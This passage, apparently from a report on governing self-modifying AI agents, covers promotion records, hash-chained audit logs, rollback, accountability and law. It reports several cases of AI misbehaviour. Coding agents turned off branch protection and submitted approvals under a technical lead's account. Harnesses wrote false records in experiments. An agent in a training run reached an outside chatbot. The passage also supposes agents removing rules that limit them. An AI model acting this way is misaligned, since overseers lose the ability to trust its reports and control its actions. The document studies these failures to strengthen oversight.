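Letting only people change these controls has a drawback even when nobody attacks them, because the agent has to wait for someone to notice that a control is wrong. The agent in the credit simulation, for example, could do nothing about a gate that still used labels from the old law. Controls can also stop matching the instructions that the agent follows, as PROCTOR's limit on examples did. Whoever changes a limit has to update the instructions at the same time, or the agent will waste attempts on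 patches that cannot pass.

People can also approve a bad change to the gate, so the set of controls should be small enough that requests to change it stay rare.

In small teams, the person who may change the controls often runs the agent on their own computer. If the browser or command line is still logged in as an administrator, the agent may be able to use the same login. A separate administrator account that requires a physical security key for each session would prevent this, provided the person logs out before starting the agent.

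## What must a promotion record show?

Even where a boundary holds, the records may not show who made each decision. At Bashi AI, the startup whose agents had turned off branch protection for individual merges, protection stayed on from 3 October 2026. Over the next two weeks, the company made 263 merges into its main branch, not counting automatic updates to outside software packages. All 263 satisfied its two-party rule, which requires an approval from an account other than the author's. But in 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by the lead.

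### Approvals without a known decider

Manji, the technical lead, studied all 786 pull requests that the company had merged since creating the repository in July. GitHub's records show which account opened, approved and merged each one. Saved transcripts of Claude Code sessions show which commands the agents issued. Manji searched the transcripts for approval and merge commands and matched each to the GitHub event that followed, allowing up to ten minutes for a direct command and four hours for a script that waited for tests. In a hand check of 30 matches, 29 were correct.

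The team began working under the approval rule on 28 September. From then until the study ended on 16 October, the account of the lead, Manji, approved 86 pull requests by colleagues, and an agent session submitted every approval. The team intended sessions to review each pull request, check that the tests had passed and then approve it through Manji's account. Sometimes the session was relaying Manji's decision, and sometimes Manji had left the decision to the session, but nobody recorded which approvals were which. Some of the 71 merges may therefore have lacked human judgement, and nobody can now find out how many.

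In 57 of the 71, the change also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on it. An agent had helped build the change and an agent had submitted the approval, yet the GitHub entry looks the same as when one person reviews another's code. The two other engineers approved the other 192 merges, but these are not a reliable comparison group because Manji had no transcripts from those engineers' computers, and one of them reported that agents draft the reviews, which the engineer then checks.

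The study covers one company with three engineers. Manji audited an account that Manji controlled, chose which incidents to report, and manages the two engineers who answered the survey. No outside auditor has assessed the evidence. The finding is more believable because it is unflattering to Manji, but the 27% reflects how one team divided its work. The underlying problem would arise wherever agents use people's accounts, because GitHub stores the same fields whether the person or the agent made the decision.

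### Checking the evidence against the merged revision

Manji tested every merge for two things, a non-author approval and a passed test, both before the merge and both on the exact revision merged. The check runs as follows:

1. Take the last commit in the pull request before the merge.
2. List the approvals that accounts other than the author's submitted before the merge. Leave out any that GitHub has dismissed or that the same reviewer later replaced.
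3. Require at least one of them to name that exact commit.
4. Among the runs of the required test on that commit, take the latest that started before the merge.
5. Require that run to have passed and finished before the merge.

A test that passes after the merge doesn't count, because it can't have informed the decision. The exact revision matters because pull requests often change after approval. Under a rule that dismisses approvals when later commits arrive, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. Reviewers approved 83 of those 84 again before the merge. Anyone who counts approvals from an exported list has to leave out the dismissed ones.

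The check uses GitHub's underlying records and doesn't rely on branch protection having worked. It confirmed all 263 merges into main, but also found merges that agents had made on unprotected branches or while protection was turned off. Checking the 786 pull requests takes about a thousand read-only requests, so a team could run the check every night.

However, the check treats a conditional approval as unconditional. Shortly after the study period, one engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a misleading figure. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix. Manji advises reviewers to put a condition in a request for changes, which blocks the merge.

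### SOC 2's criterion for changes

Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria for these audits in *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). Under criterion CC8.1, which covers change management, an organisation should authorise, document, test, approve and implement changes to its software, data and procedures. The AICPA revised the accompanying guidance in 2022, but Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, notes that the criteria stayed the same.

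CC8.1 doesn't require two people, but Bashi AI chose approval by someone other than the author as its evidence that it controls changes. Manji expects an auditor to read the 71 approvals as the technical lead's own decisions. By the end of the study, 43 of those changes had reached production, the live product. Manji therefore proposes that a company disclose such approvals and keep a record showing that a person with authority owned each decision.

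The guidance on CC8.1 assumes that an organisation authorises a change before anyone develops it. A self-modifying agent usually detects a failure and writes a candidate change before anyone has asked for one. The organisation could cover this with a standing authorisation, such as a policy that lets the agent draft rules for one project. Each entry in the record then has to name the policy, or an auditor can't tell an authorised draft from an unauthorised one.

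The guidance also allows for emergency changes. Manji points out that a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure is a different finding from no approval. An entry should therefore give the actual time of the approval, even if it was late, and name the emergency rule the team relied on.

### The fields of a record

Platforms already supply some of the fields. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) describes commits that name Copilot as the author and the person who set the task as co-author, with a link to the session's log. Such commits identify the proposer if the agent works under its own name. At Bashi AI, the lead's account had opened 428 pull requests with no sign of an agent. Transcripts existed for 342 of these, and they showed that agent sessions had opened 330 of them.

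A promotion record needs more than an account name to show who made the decision. Manji argues that a record of a decision carries weight only if it comes through a channel that the agent can't use, such as an account that no agent holds. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates the same point with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. The firm's policy requires each approval to be a permission issued by its authorisation server. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged that a user had clicked to confirm it, but the server held no approval for that recipient and attachment, so Zhao counts the email as a violation. Similarly, a click on "OK" in the agent's own chat window is weak evidence that a person approved a promotion. The approval should come from a separate service and include the candidate's hash.

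The evidence field needs to record the gate's version as well as its verdict. Bashi AI's required check was called "test" throughout the study, but the team split it into several jobs on 7 October, so passes before and after that date covered different things. GitHub also shows only the current protection settings. Without the version, someone investigating a year later would know that a change had passed, but not what the gate checked at the time.

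The following entry is invented. It records the promotion of the timeout rule from the earlier example, with shortened hashes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate | Adds to the testing rules: "If a test fails because of a network timeout, run it once more." Hash 7d1e |
| Versions | Harness a41c before, 93f0 after |
| Proposer | Agent session 2291, running harness a41c; Tom Reyes started the session |
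| Evidence | Gate version 14, run 880, finished 14:02: 6 tasks repaired, 0 broken, 194 unchanged |
| Decider | Maria Okafor, who approved 7d1e at 15:10 using a security key: "I forced a timeout and a wrong answer. The agent reran only the timeout." |
| Authority relied on | Promotion policy, version 6: one person other than the requester may approve a rule for a single project |
| Executor | The promotion service's own account |
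| Time | In force from 15:12 UTC on 3 March |
| Rollback target | Harness a41c, stored in full, and the search index from the same date |

A program can fill in everything except Okafor's comment. The agent's explanation of its change could go in a separate field marked as the proposer's claim, so that nobody mistakes it for evidence.

If the automated gate makes the decision, the record should list the gate as the decider and the policy under which someone put it in charge as the authority. Listing a person as the decider because they set up the gate would recreate Bashi AI's problem.

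The order of logging and deployment also matters. Akhtyamov's credit-screening agent can deploy a change only after the gate has written its log entry. If the system crashes between the two steps, the log contains a promotion that never happened, which is easy to spot by comparing the log with the live harness. If deployment came first, a crash could leave a live change with no log entry.

### Rejected candidates

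Akhtyamov's gate logs every decision, including rejections. In the run described earlier, 25 rejections came before the correct repair. Across the 90 runs under the full rule, a log of promotions alone would have left out 98% of the gate's decisions.

One reason to keep the rejections is that they affect how convincing a success is. In the invented entry, the rule repaired six tasks and broke none. By the paired test that Wang and colleagues use, a useless rule that changes six results at random would do this well with probability $1/64$, or 1.6%. If the agent had tried 30 such rules, however, the chance that at least one would do this well is

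$$1 - \left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^{30} \approx 0.38.$$

A promotion record must include the rejected attempts as well as the approved one. The same evidence is weaker on a thirtieth attempt than on a first, and only the rejections show how many attempts came before approval. They also show whether an agent kept rewording a refused rule until it passed.

Rejections can also reveal a broken gate. When Akhtyamov's gate used labels from the old law, it rejected every candidate. A log of only promotions would have been empty, as it would be for an agent that proposed nothing. The full log contains thousands of rejections, all for the same reason, which should prompt someone to check the labels.

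Storing the rejections takes little space when each entry is a short text. The simulation wrote 43,814 entries across 540 logs. Long pieces of code would need more space, but a log can hold the hash and the verdict while the code itself is in ordinary storage.

### Chaining the entries together

A plain log file is easy to edit afterwards. Hash chaining makes such edits visible by including each entry's hash in the next one. In the authorisation system described in *aiAuthZ* (2026), each row stores its sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash, which the system computes as

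$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, i,\, e_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $i$ the sequence number and $e_i$ the content of the entry. A chain of three entries might look like this, again with invented hashes:

| No. | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule A rejected: it broke 9 solved tasks | 0000 | 5b2e |
| 2 | Rule B promoted; decider: automated gate | 5b2e | c418 |
| 3 | Rule B withdrawn | c418 | 90fa |

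Suppose rule B did damage, and someone changes entry 2 to name Maria Okafor as the decider. The content now gives a different hash, say 17d3, which doesn't match the stored c418. If the forger replaces c418 with 17d3, entry 3 still contains c418. The forger has to correct entry 3 as well, which changes that entry's hash from 90fa.

After that, the chain is consistent again. Only someone who kept a copy of 90fa where the forger couldn't reach it can detect the forgery. The same is true if the forger deletes entry 3, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. So aiAuthZ lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) builds on systems that periodically write it to a blockchain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator also runs the outside storage, anyone relying on the log must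 still trust the operator.

A secret key gives further protection. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a chain in which nobody can compute a valid hash without the key. The researchers altered, deleted, reordered and forged entries in 500 trials, and verification detected the tampering every time. The mathematics predicts this result, so it mainly shows that the software works. The deletion trials removed an entry only from the middle of the chain, not the end. The result also doesn't apply to a forger who has the key, so neither the proposer nor the executor should hold it.

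### False entries in a valid chain

Hash chaining protects an entry after it is written, but it can't show that the entry was true. For example, it would have preserved the false entries in Bashi AI's change log. On 1 October a merge script misread the test results and merged four pull requests, and the log recorded all four as having passed. Three had failed the required test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge.

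In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 false records passed the hash chain's verification. The researchers also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. They relied on a language model to judge the source code, and a second model from another company also found none.

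A harness can unintentionally leave events out of its records. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, rejects any reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar gap affected 19 of 28 unmodified runs in one part of the study.

Reading a record more carefully is a poor way to detect tampering. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked models whether the records had been altered. One model identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote among three, identified 37% of the altered records.

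A second, independently written record worked much better. The researchers placed a separate program between the harness and the model, and logged the processes the harness started. They then checked the harness's record against this log for missing and invented items. The comparison caught all 28 false records. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

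Promotions often have a second record already, because the repository host logs merges and the test system logs its runs. A team can compare these logs with the promotion log to find live changes without an entry and entries without a change. But the two sets of logs must get their information separately. In another of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the harness changed a failed test into a passed one before the model saw it, so the log of messages to the model also recorded a pass. The log of processes still showed that the test had failed.

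Zhao's method uses such comparisons to reach a verdict on a claim. The team first specifies the claim, the policy version, the period, the records and who writes each one. Suppose the claim is that a person approved every rule promoted in March under version 6 of the policy. The repository lists 40 promotions, but a separate approval service has matching approvals for only 39.

| What the auditor has | Verdict on the claim |
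|---|---|
| A complete approval log with no match for the 40th promotion | Contradicted |
| An approval log that lost the entries for the day in question | Undecidable |
| Only the agent's own log, which shows 40 approved promotions | Undecidable |

The third verdict is justified because an agent that left an unapproved promotion out of its log would produce the same evidence as one whose promotions were all approved. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that would have contained any unapproved promotion, and an approval for every promotion in it. A single unapproved promotion is enough to contradict the claim. By this standard, Bashi AI could support the claim that a second account approved all 263 merges, but whether a second person did is undecidable.

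### Replaying an agent from its log

An investigator may also want to know what the agent would have done without a particular change. Akhtyamov's log is enough to reconstruct the harness in force at any time, but that harness may behave differently when it is run again. If another company hosts the model, that company may have updated it. Tools may also return different data. Pinning the model's version and saving the tools' responses would help, as would regularly sending the model a fixed set of prompts to see whether its answers change.

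Event-sourced agents keep much more of what a replay needs. Most agents store their rules, memory and results in various places and write a separate log. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, which instead appends every event to one log, including changes to the agent's rules, and calculates the agent's current state from that log. If the agent adopted a rule at event 90, replaying the first 89 events restores the state from before the rule.

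Language models don't always give the same answer twice, so ActiveGraph saves each response under a hash of the full request and reuses it during a replay instead of calling the model. In a strict mode, it also reruns the agent's own routines and compares each new event with the recorded one, stopping at the first difference. The demonstration produced 671 events, including 103 model calls, and two runs from the same saved responses gave identical logs.

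ActiveGraph can also copy a run up to a chosen event and continue it with a different rule. It reuses the saved responses for the shared history, so repeating that part requires no new model calls. A gate could use this to compare an agent with and without a candidate from the same starting point. The model generates new responses after the split, so the two branches may differ by chance, and a single comparison is weak evidence of the candidate's effect.

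Nakajima says the paper neither builds nor measures a self-improving agent, so the system's advantages for promotion and rollback are inferred from its design. The system has to replay the whole history each time and has no way yet to condense a long log. Replaying an earlier state doesn't take back an email that the agent has sent. The runtime also writes its own log, so a false tool result in it will reappear in every replay.

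### How long to keep the evidence

Claude Code deletes its transcripts after about 30 days. Manji's transcripts therefore began on 14 September, although the repository dated from 21 July, and the study could not match commands to approvals for the first eight weeks. If Manji had started the work in late November, Claude Code would already have deleted the transcripts for the whole period. GitHub would still have shown 263 properly approved merges, with no sign that agents had submitted 71 of the approvals.

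The evidence for past protection settings was also weak. Bashi AI's GitHub plan did not include access to the organisation's audit log, so Manji reconstructed earlier settings from the transcripts and from a change log that agents had helped to write.

A fixed retention period that starts at approval works badly for promotion records, because a rule can stay in force for years before anyone notices the harm it does. It would be safer to start the period when the team withdraws the change and make it long enough for delayed problems to appear, subject to any legal minimum. The team must also keep the full text of the old version, since a hash can identify a file but can't restore it.

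An agent's transcript may contain whatever the agent has read, which is a good reason not to keep everything. Bashi AI's product, for example, reads borrowers' confidential financial documents. aiAuthZ stores sensitive content encrypted and erases it after the retention period. It keeps the rest of each row and adds an entry to the chain recording the erasure. The hashes cover a fingerprint of the content and the decision, but not the encrypted data, so the chain still verifies after the erasure.

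After the erasure, an auditor can confirm what the decision was but can't re-examine the material behind it. A promotion record should therefore contain the main evidence in its own fields. The invented entry, for example, includes the number of repaired and broken tasks and Okafor's description of her test. The team can then delete the transcript and still explain why it accepted the change.

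## Who answers for a promoted change, and who may withdraw it?

When a promoted change does harm, a good promotion record shows which agent wrote it, who or what approved it, and under which policy. It doesn't show who must explain the harm or pay for it, because that depends on job descriptions, contracts and law. The party that caused the change, the party with authority over it and the party that answers for its effects can all be different.

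### A harmful rule that no person read

In an invented example, a travel company's customer-service agent has a long queue of unfinished refund requests. The agent proposes a rule: "Close a refund request if the customer has not sent the documents within seven days." Lena Brandt, who manages customer service, has written a policy that lets an AI reviewer approve new handling rules if every test passes. The tests pass, the reviewer approves the rule, and it goes live on Monday.

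But documents that customers send by post take ten days to reach the system, so the agent closes those customers' requests too. On Wednesday, Samir Haddad, who leads the support team, sees the first complaints. He isn't sure whether he is allowed to remove the rule, so he emails Brandt, who is travelling. By Friday the agent has wrongly closed 400 requests.

| Party | Part in causing the harm | Authority | What they answer for |
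|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Wrote the rule and closed the requests | To propose rules and handle requests | Nothing |
| The AI reviewer | Approved the rule | To approve rules under Brandt's policy | Nothing |
| Lena Brandt | Wrote the policy | To narrow or cancel the reviewer's authority | Letting the reviewer decide about refunds |
| Samir Haddad | Left the rule running | Unclear | Little, since nobody had told him he could act |
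| The company | Ran the agent | Over everyone above | The customers' losses |

The agent and the reviewer did most to cause the harm, but neither can compensate a customer or lose a job over it. The company can replace them, but that only prevents future mistakes.

Brandt never saw the rule, so it would be unfair to treat her as if she had read and approved it. She does answer for delegating the approval, so her employer can ask whether she tested the reviewer on rules about refunds and why nobody could act while she was away. If her policy had excluded refunds and the reviewer had approved the rule anyway, whoever tested and chose the reviewer would have to answer for that. If Brandt had no authority over refunds herself, she couldn't have delegated it, and the approval would be invalid even though the log would show that the reviewer had followed the policy.

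*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in frontier AI, proposes recording who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it and what happened. A record of who could overrule the change would have helped Haddad, provided the company had decided this before Monday. But people who can overrule a change don't necessarily have to answer for it, and if fifty employees can remove a rule, each may assume that somebody else will.

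The paper therefore also calls for every agent to have a named owner, who states in one line what the agent is for. The agent gets only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and it stops running on its expiry date unless someone has extended the date. The paper cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered agents running without anyone's approval, while only a fifth had a procedure for taking agents out of use. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper treats the figures as rough.

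Technical identifiers mainly help establish the cause. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes work by Chan and colleagues on infrastructure for agents, including identity binding, which links an agent to its user or deployer. Such a link could prove that the agent belonged to the travel company but couldn't show whether Brandt had authority over refunds.

Responsibility is harder to assign if an agent also prepares the decision that a person signs. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour. If the agent had drafted Brandt's policy and offered her three versions, she would still have been the one who approved it, but the choice would have been less her own. She could reasonably answer for failing to seek other advice, and the company for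 a procedure that didn't provide any.

### The Oxford and SaferAI analysis

Haddad was uncertain who could remove the rule, and what the largest AI companies publish about themselves leaves a similar uncertainty. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of coding agents inside such companies. Help Net Security's report on anchoring is based on this analysis. Of the paper's four authors, one works at the University of Oxford, one works at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, and two are independent.

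The researchers modelled a generic company from public documents, mainly those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and applied three methods that engineers developed for industries such as aviation:

- **STECA** treats the published safety frameworks as a design document. For each control, the researchers noted who exercises it, what it acts on and how that person or system learns whether it worked. Where the documents gave no answer, they recorded a gap and did not guess.
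- **STPA** examines how a control could be unsafe, for instance because someone uses it too late or stops using it too soon.
- **FRAM** examines how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result even if nothing has failed.

The first method produced a model with 15 controllers and 21 control relationships, and about 50 points on which the published design was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents describe monitoring and code review in some detail. But four controls have no publicly named person or team to carry them out:

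- keeping the policy on agents' access to sensitive resources up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

An executive-level safety officer may authorise temporary internal deployment of a model before a full audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found no named counterpart who can pause the model or withdraw that deployment.

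This asymmetry may be smaller than it sounds. Under the same model, the safety officer can generally "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, so the officer may well be able to withdraw an AI model too. The researchers don't claim that nobody inside the companies has these powers, since somebody may hold them without public disclosure. But outsiders can't check whether anyone does, and an employee who sees a problem at night needs to know whom to call.

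Another gap is closer to Brandt's case. The documents name the systems that enforce limits on agents, such as the sandbox and the list of permitted commands, but not who writes the policies they enforce. A system can enforce a bad policy without error. Code review examines one change at a time, so it may not reveal that a year of small exceptions has made the policy much looser.

The researchers' FRAM analysis describes how this could happen. Exceptions accumulate, staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows. Each decision is sensible by itself but reduces the safety margin. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly describes a predictable path of expanding autonomy, shrinking oversight and eroding understanding, which organisations have to actively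 resist.

These are hypotheses about what could go wrong. The researchers had no operational data and used language models to help generate candidate scenarios. They acknowledge that other analysts could draw the system differently. To test the hypotheses, they want companies to publish summary figures, such as the time from an alert to an intervention and the number and age of permission exceptions. They also want companies to give an auditor the full data in confidence.

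### Why more people can have the power to withdraw

A company can let more people withdraw a change than promote one, because a mistaken withdrawal usually costs less than a mistaken promotion. Let $p$ be the probability that a live change is harmful, $H$ the hourly cost of leaving a harmful change in place, and $B$ the hourly cost of doing without a good one. Withdrawing the change is better when

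$$pH > (1-p)B, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If a harmful change does 19 times as much damage per hour as the loss of a good one, anyone who thinks there is more than a 5% chance of harm should withdraw it. Haddad's complaints on Wednesday would easily have met that standard. He only needed to know that customers were losing refunds and that the company had managed without the rule the week before. He didn't need to know about the post.

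A support lead, an on-call engineer or an automatic monitor could therefore be allowed to withdraw a change that none of them could promote. To keep this from bypassing approval, a withdrawal has to restore a stored version exactly, since otherwise someone could introduce new behaviour and call it a rollback. Putting the change back also has to count as a new promotion.

The argument fails for changes that protect something. If a promoted change closed a security hole, withdrawing it reopens the hole, so $B$ may be larger than $H$. An agent that may withdraw any of its own rules could also remove a rule that limits what it can do. A company should therefore mark protective changes at promotion and require the same approval to remove them as to add them. Nor should these changes expire automatically, because a safeguard shouldn't lapse when nobody renews it.

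There is also a case against giving machines this power. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, include shutdowns of agents and training runs among the decisions a company might reserve for people. A misaligned monitor could, for example, shut them down to obstruct safety research. If companies do let AI systems stop jobs or remove access without a person's involvement, the researchers want them to report those cases separately. A reasonable compromise for harness changes is to let a monitor suspend a change immediately and have a person decide within a few hours whether to restore it.

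### Staged release and late monitoring

In a staged release, a change first reaches a small share of users or tasks, as when Anthropic's employees try new Claude Code features before the public does. This limits the harm a bad change can do before someone withdraws it. If an agent handles $r$ tasks an hour and a share $s$ of them use the new version, the number of tasks exposed is

$$N = s\,r\,(t_1 + t_2 + t_3),$$

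where $t_1$ is the time until a monitor raises a flag, $t_2$ the time until a person starts to review it, and $t_3$ the time until that person has dealt with the problem. The three delays come from Pistillo and colleagues, who propose their sum as a measure that companies should report.

They illustrate this with an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent in a training run used the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another 2.5 hours. About nine-tenths of the total time of up to 2.8 hours came after the person started looking, so a faster monitor would have made little difference.

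With the same delays, a bad change to an agent that handles 2,000 conversations an hour would affect about 5,600 conversations after a full release, but only 56 if 1% of conversations used the new version. The disadvantage is that a small stage can easily miss a rare fault. If the change harms one conversation in 500, the chance of seeing at least one case among 56 is

$$1 - \left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{56} \approx 0.11.$$

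A 95% chance would take about 1,500 conversations, or 75 hours at this stage, even if someone recognises the harm when it happens. A three-day stage won't reveal a fault that takes a month to appear, and employees who test a change may never use it the way customers do.

Some monitoring reports too late to prevent a promotion. Carlucci and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both say their monitoring of internal agents runs after a session ends. OpenAI's monitoring covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes. By then, somebody may already have reviewed and merged the agent's pull request. The monitor's score can still prompt a rollback, but only if the change is reversible and someone has the authority to reverse it.

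For changes to an agent's own harness, the executor could wait for the score. Few such changes are so urgent that a half-hour delay matters, and those that are could go through the emergency procedure.

Waiting helps less if people have to examine every flag. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, which automatic filters and summaries reduce to about 50 for people to read. At that rate, people would need 100 weeks to review an incident that produced 5,000 such cases. A company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency, but a rule that automatically suspends the latest promotion when flags surge would not have to wait for them.

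### What a rollback can't restore

On Friday, Brandt calls back and Haddad removes the rule. The 400 requests are still closed, because restoring the harness changes only what the agent does next. Someone has to find the requests, reopen them and write to the customers. Finding them is easy if the agent's log records the harness version with every action. Otherwise, staff may have to read each closed request to work out why the agent closed it, which is slow. Carlucci and colleagues' model of incident response also lists reversing the consequences separately from fixing the system.

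Some consequences are permanent. For example, a customer who missed a bank's deadline because of the closed request may not get another chance. A gradual release reduces the number of such cases but doesn't repair any of them. For a change that could lead to irreversible actions, the company can still require separate approval for each action, so that promoting the rule doesn't authorise every action the agent later takes under it.

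Later changes can also depend on the one being withdrawn. Suppose the agent had added a second rule on Thursday to email every customer whose request the first rule closed and invite them to apply again. Without the first rule, the second does nothing. In a worse case, a later rule might rely on incomplete requests having already been removed, and start paying them out once the first rule is gone.

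The gate tested the second rule only with the first one in force, so nobody has tested the harness with the second rule alone. The company can return to Monday morning's version, which it knows, but it would lose every good change since then. Or it can remove only the bad rule and run the gate on what is left, which takes longer. The older version is usually the safest option while that test runs.

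Sometimes the older version is no longer acceptable. In Akhtyamov's credit-screening simulation, a lender that withdrew a repair after the law had changed would go back to flagging people under the old law. The lender would need a fallback other than the previous harness. Carlucci and colleagues mention two that AI companies describe: a weaker but trusted model and a process run by people. The fallback has to exist before the promotion, since a company that has dismissed its manual reviewers can't return to manual review immediately.

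### What the law requires

The EU, California and US banking rules discussed here mostly require companies to plan for changes, keep records and be able to intervene. None of them requires a person to approve each change that an agent makes to itself.

The EU AI Act sets its main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. The Commission notes that the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, changed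 Article 43 and that the online text doesn't yet include the amendments.

How this applies to an agent that edits its harness is uncertain. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which seems to fit an agent that writes itself a new rule. The recital also gives a change of software architecture as an example of a change that may require a new assessment, and a large harness edit could be such a change.

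Akhtyamov argues that a provider can determine changes in advance by documenting the permitted edits and the rule for admitting them. This is plausible for the simulation, where the proposer chose from a short list of thresholds, match types and checks. A language model that writes rules in free text has no such list, so its provider would have to argue that a fixed test for accepting changes is enough to predetermine the changes. The wording of Article 43 doesn't clearly support that. No supervisor has reviewed Akhtyamov's interpretation.

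Even when a change requires a new assessment, the provider carries it out itself for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems in use, including by stopping them, so it is closer to a power to withdraw than to a duty to approve. Akhtyamov maps Article 14 to two practices, having the compliance department write the rule and referring difficult cases to people, and treats human approval before deployment as the company's choice.

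These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the European Union's Digital Omnibus, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers the sections that contain Articles 12 and 14. Article 43, on conformity assessment, is in another section, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

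Under the same regulation, a high-risk system already on the market before the duties begin generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore run an older lending agent outside these rules until the agent's own changes added up to a significant one. Someone at the company would need to track the cumulative change, since a gate that approves small changes one at a time wouldn't detect when it became significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

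California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of the most advanced models. According to Carlucci and colleagues, it requires them to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also produce quarterly summaries, protect whistleblowers, and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. An agent that found a way to promote its own changes at such a company would be circumventing oversight, so the assessment should cover that possibility. However, the duties concern catastrophic risk and would not cover a smaller incident such as the closing of 400 refund requests.

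US banking regulators replaced their guidance on model risk on 17 April 2026. Akhtyamov reports that the new version, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators have announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, which could lead to further guidance. For now, a bank with a self-modifying agent has no official template for controlling the agent's changes. The laws on lending and consumer protection still apply to the bank's decisions, however it makes them.

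Companies can set stricter rules for themselves. Pistillo and colleagues report that people still make the consequential decisions at AI companies, such as whether to deploy a model. Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as its agents take on more research, but has not specified which ones.

Two bills in the US Congress would give the government emergency powers over AI systems. The FRONTIER Act would give them to the Secretary of Commerce, and the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would give them to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Pistillo and colleagues warn that officials could not use such powers in time unless companies first told them how much of the companies' work agents already control.
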